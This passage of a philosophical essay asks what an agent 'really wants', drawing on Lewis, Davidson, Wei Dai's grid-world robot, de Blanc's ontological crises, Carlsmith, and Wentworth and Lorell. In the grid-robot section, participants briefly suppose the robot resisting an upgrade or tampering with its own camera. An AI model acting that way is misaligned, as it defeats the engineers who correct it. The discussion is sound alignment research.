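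But Lewis accepts that two sorts of indeterminacy are hard to deny. One concerns how to divide sentences into meaningful parts, as with "gavagai". The other arises when no interpretation satisfies all the principles and several compromises are equally good, as in his example of a compulsive thief's confused desires. He rejects only a third possibility, that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. He says that if someone proved the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

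This is a declaration of faith, as Lewis acknowledges by calling it his "Credo", and no proof could count against it. It also covers fewer people than it seems to, because most people have wants that conflict. Suppose the man who takes the cake also buys diet books and tells his friends he wishes he could stop. We can explain his lunches by saying that he wants the cake, or the books by saying that he wants to be thin, but neither explains both. Like the thief, he fits the principles imperfectly whichever way we interpret him, so Lewis can allow that there may be no single right answer.

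Lewis (1983) later decided, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that asking about Karl alone would be right only if Karl were a unique being. He also had to answer the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that new principles can't settle what words refer to, because people could reinterpret the words used to state those principles.

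Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others, and that an interpretation is better if it uses the more natural ones. A standard example of an unnatural property is "grue", which applies to green things until a certain date and to blue things afterwards. A woman who has so far collected only green stones might have wanted grue ones all along, but Lewis would say that she wants green ones. This is a sensible way to exclude bizarre wants, but it does little to settle what the man with the diet books wants, since wanting cake and wanting to be thin are both ordinary.

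Donald Davidson, whose work on interpretation Lewis was partly answering, thought that much of the remaining indeterminacy was harmless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade, which gives us no reason to doubt that temperature is real. The encyclopedia also describes a speaker who often calls green things, such as emeralds, "blue". We can say that she means green by the word, or that she means blue and is wrong about the colour of emeralds. Davidson thought that nothing in the world makes one of these accounts right and the other wrong.

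Suppose she asks for a blue scarf. Both accounts predict that she will be pleased with a green one, but on the first account she gets what she wants, and on the second she only thinks she does. Switching between the accounts therefore changes whether she gets what she wants, whereas converting Fahrenheit to centigrade never changes whether one room is warmer than another. The indeterminacy may be harmless to someone who wants to predict what she will do, but it isn't harmless to someone who wants to help her.

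### A robot that lives in a grid

Wei Dai, a commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, raised a similar difficulty for a much simpler mind. He replaced Alexander's robot with one that behaves the same way but does plan. It models the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells. It always predicts that firing at a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and its utility function counts every blue cell as bad. Wei Dai asked what this robot "actually wants", since the world is not a grid of coloured cells.

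Alexander could say that his robot had no goal because it represented no outcome to achieve. This robot has a goal written into its program, where anybody can read it, but it still isn't clear what would satisfy the robot. We will suppose that each cell keeps the last colour the camera recorded there until the camera looks at that place again. Here are three things that "fewer blue cells" could mean in the real world, and four actions that would distinguish them.

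| Action | Fewer objects that reflect mainly blue light | Less blue light reaching the camera | Fewer blue cells in the stored grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint a blue wall grey and look at it again | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved |
| Switch off a blue lamp shining on a white wall and look at it again | Not achieved | Achieved | Achieved |
| Leave the camera facing a grey wall | Not achieved | Achieved | Not achieved |
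| Change the blue entries in the stored grid to grey | Not achieved | Not achieved | Achieved |

When the robot destroys an ordinary blue object and looks at the place again, it achieves all three goals, so its usual behaviour isn't evidence for one goal over the others. The program isn't either, because it contains only cells, with no lamps, cameras or stored entries.

One participant, steven0461, replied by asking who cares what the robot actually wants, and added that the robot certainly doesn't. The robot indeed has no use for an answer, because its program already picks an action in every situation. But an engineer who plans to give the robot a better model of the world needs an answer, because he has to specify what the new model should count as blue.

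Another participant answered that the robot wants to take whichever action will leave the fewest blue cells in the world *according to its current model*. This predicts everything the robot does, including its shots at the hologram. But it describes how the robot chooses, and the participant admitted that it probably matches no coherent preference about the real world. He thought the engineer's problem was irrelevant because the robot would never agree to the upgrade. The engineer could upgrade it anyway, because a robot whose model contains only coloured cells can't represent an upgrade and so can't resist one.

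A third reply was that the robot wants to see less blue in its grid, so tampering with its camera would satisfy it as well as firing its laser would. That could be true of a robot that understood its camera, but this one predicts only what its shots will do to cells, so it would never plan to tamper with the camera.

### When an agent's model of the world changes

Peter de Blanc discussed the engineer's problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is an agent's model of what the world contains. If an agent's goal is stated in terms of one model and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. One approach he considers is to match the states of the two models so that actions have effects as similar as possible in both. The agent can then value each new state as much as the old state it matches.

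For example, in the grid robot's old model, firing at a blue cell always changes the cell's colour. In a better model, firing at a blue wall burns off the paint, while firing at a hologram does nothing. A correspondence that keeps the effects of actions similar will therefore tend to match blue cells with blue objects and leave out holograms. The upgraded robot would ignore the hologram, and might even think of shooting the projector if it found that doing so helped make blue objects disappear.

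This way of choosing is workable and less arbitrary than letting the engineer pick the meaning he likes, but the result depends on which effects he tries to preserve. An engineer who cared more about preserving what the camera records would match blue cells with blue light, so the hologram would count. Nothing in the old program determines which similarity matters. The method gives the new robot a definite goal without showing that the old robot already had it.

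Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the thread, proposed a way to identify an agent's goals. Let *A* be the agent's action and *O* some fact that the action affects. The dependence *A* → *O* specifies what *O* would be for each action the agent could take. If this dependence helps explain why the agent did *A*, then *O* is a candidate for its goal, and the more the dependence explains, the better the candidate. The idea resembles the test in *Discovering Agents* for whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

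Nesov's proposal excludes the empty goal of doing exactly what one does. The dependence of *A* on itself is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't explain why the agent did one thing rather than another. This is an advantage over methods that look only for a goal that fits the behaviour.

The proposal gives a strange result for the grid robot. The robot fires at the hologram although firing changes nothing, and would keep firing if all its shots were harmless. The shots' effects on the grid therefore explain why it fires, but their effects on the real world do not. Nesov concluded that the robot's goal is about a grid world, not ours. If it were extremely rational, it might spend its existence here trying to influence such a world. For example, if the inhabitants of a grid world were simulating our world, it could try to send them a signal. He allowed that the robot might instead be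 referring to our world, but thought its values might then collapse.

We don't usually interpret people in this way. If someone thinks that colour is a simple property of surfaces, and then learns that it depends on the light and the observer, we say that he was mistaken about this world, not that he was right about another one. The robot's camera is also pointed at our world, which is a good reason to treat its grid as a bad picture of our rooms. But then we have to say what the grid is a picture of, and the table shows three possibilities.

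Nesov's proposal has other problems. It shows what matters to an agent, but not whether the agent wants more or less of it. A robot that wants fewer blue cells and plans competently would fire the same shots as one that wants more and always picks the worst plan. The proposal also gives the wrong answer for the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which takes the five no matter how much the other bill is worth. Another participant doubted that an observer could recover the dependence from behaviour. Nesov later decided his draft of a fuller account was no good and set it aside to improve his mathematics.

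### Asking the person

In steven0461's view, people differ from the robot because they have a further part that we can ask about what they want. If his picture of the world changed strangely and somebody asked him what he wanted, he could say that he had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. He thinks we find out what someone values by asking whatever system they would choose to answer the question, not by extrapolating from their past behaviour.

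This is closer to what people do when their picture of the world changes. A man who wants a blue kitchen still wants one after learning that colour depends on the light. He thinks about whether he is usually there in the daytime or the evening and chooses his paint accordingly. He has an answer now, but like Dennett's customer ordering baked beans, he may not have had one before anyone raised the question.

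Other participants had doubts. One said that people's philosophical intuitions differ much more than their basic desires, so this method would give people very different values. He added that his own reflective values gave a lot of weight to his basic desires anyway. Another hoped to avoid the problem because pleasure and pain seem to motivate people, and no better model of the world could show that these don't exist. This may work for someone who only wants to be free of pain, but it doesn't help a father who wants his children to be safe, since he cares about the children and not only about how he feels.

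The method also requires something in the agent that will act on the answer. The robot lacks this, since it talks about a wiser version of itself and then goes back to shooting at blue.

Many people who think about values hold a general version of this view. They think a person's real values are the ones that person would hold if they were fully informed and had reflected well. On this view, there is a true answer to what the man with the cake wants, even if he never works it out.

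The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had leaned towards this view but raised three doubts about it in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). One is circularity, because a person needs values to decide which sort of reflection counts as ideal. Another is indeterminacy, because different ways of reflecting may lead the same person to different values. The third is passivity, because someone who treats his values as a fact about a hypothetical self may overlook that he has to decide how much authority to give that self. Carlsmith concludes that people can choose to defer to such a self but don't have to.

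The most damaging doubt here is about indeterminacy. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's work, discussed below, imagines being born among children with a strict work ethic and coming to feel good about doing one's duty. If the same child's parents had set puzzles, he might have come to love solving them instead. Each adult might approve, on reflection, of how he had turned out. We could reasonably call certain values the true answer if all the reasonable ways of reflecting led to them, but nobody has shown that they do.

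### Values on a screen

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, the AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2024) defend a different kind of true answer. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists outside the screen, but a viewer can still learn about it. He can predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, or notice a scratch he had missed. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that treating the pictures as views of one object makes them easier to predict or shorter to describe.

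Wentworth and Lorell think that a person learns about his own values from the stream of reward signals in his brain. They count his values as real to the extent that we can describe those signals compactly as the output of one consistent set of values. This applies Dennett's test for a pattern to signals inside the head instead of outward behaviour. They accept that the signals might have no such compact description, in which case people who deny that these values exist would be right.

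Wentworth and Lorell distinguish changing one's values from learning about them. People's bodies give them different reward signals as they age or have children, so the shortest description is that their values have changed. But a man who thinks he wants power may feel unexpectedly squeamish when he has to hurt people to get it. If he would always have felt this way, he was wrong about his values. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a third case. They compare it to half the television screen turning solid blue, which a viewer would blame on the television and not on the squirgle it was showing.

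Compression settles some cases. Rats avoid salt until they are deprived of it, and then they seek it. One commenter preferred to say that the rats always value keeping their bodies in balance. One reply was that this is right if that single value describes the signals more briefly than two values, one for before the deprivation and one for after.

It is less successful at distinguishing values from faults in the signal. In a discussion of an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, a commenter considers someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill. We can say that she values singing and illness distorts the signal, or that what she values is singing while healthy. The commenter argues that both descriptions fit all the data, and that no evidence could settle which is correct, even in principle.

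Comparing the lengths of the two descriptions gives us no reason to prefer either. Suppose that she sings on 100 days and is ill on ten of them. Both descriptions need the same list of ten days, and with it both predict every signal. If illness spoils food and company as well, each description can still state the exception once. The first says that illness distorts her signals, and the second says that all her values apply only while she is healthy, without adding "while healthy" to each value. Moving the exception from the signals to the values therefore adds no length, much as reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost none.

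A television viewer knows how televisions usually fail. We also know how a drug acts on the brain, but users who call it wonderful and users who say it hijacks them can both accept the chemistry. One commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* thinks the difference is whether a person likes the thought of himself pursuing the drug. If so, people classify the signal partly by what they already value, and Carlsmith's worry about circularity applies here too.

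Another participant in the earlier discussion rejects the idea that people discover their values. If he tries escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, he will find out what they are like to eat, but he thinks it is an empty question whether he always liked them. Someone replied that even without an existing liking for escamoles, he could have had a way of forming tastes that would nearly always have led him to like them. In that sense, a want can reasonably be said to exist before anyone notices it. The answer for escamoles is definite because most ordinary circumstances would lead to the same result. Someone whose tastes depend on which dish he happens to try first would have nothing definite to discover.

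Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post claims only that brains treat "our values" as something to learn about. In the discussion, a defender of the post compares this to a program that is certain it lives in Conway's Game of Life but gets its input from a webcam. The program will try to learn the positions of gliders, although the room contains none. Like Wei Dai's robot, it has a model that doesn't match its world, and its attempts to learn about gliders are no evidence that there are any.

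### Values within a model of a person

Charlie Steiner, who also writes on AI alignment, holds that a person's values exist only within some chosen model of that person. Someone who says that a woman wants to eat a strawberry is already describing the world in terms of people, strawberries and acts of eating. A model built purely for accurate prediction might contain none of these. If engineers trained a machine to find the best predictive model and then asked it what she wanted, they might be asking about something the model doesn't include.

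A simpler or more efficient model would not necessarily give a description that people would recognise, since people's own theories of psychology have changed over the centuries. On Steiner's view, what an agent wants therefore depends partly on human judgement. To learn what people want, a machine would have to learn how people model one another, as well as how they behave.

People don't accept just any model of what someone wants, so not just anything can count as that person's values. A model in which the man with the diet books wants his house to burn down would have to explain why he bought a smoke alarm, calls the fire brigade and looks so upset. In every model that people would seriously use, he wants the house to stay standing, but in some he wants the cake and in others he wants to be free of it.

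A helper can therefore treat it as true that the man doesn't want a fire, without first deciding which model is correct. For the cake, the helper has to choose a model or let the man choose one. If the man thinks it over and decides to give up cake, the helper has an answer to act on, but the decision doesn't show that he had wanted to give it up all along.
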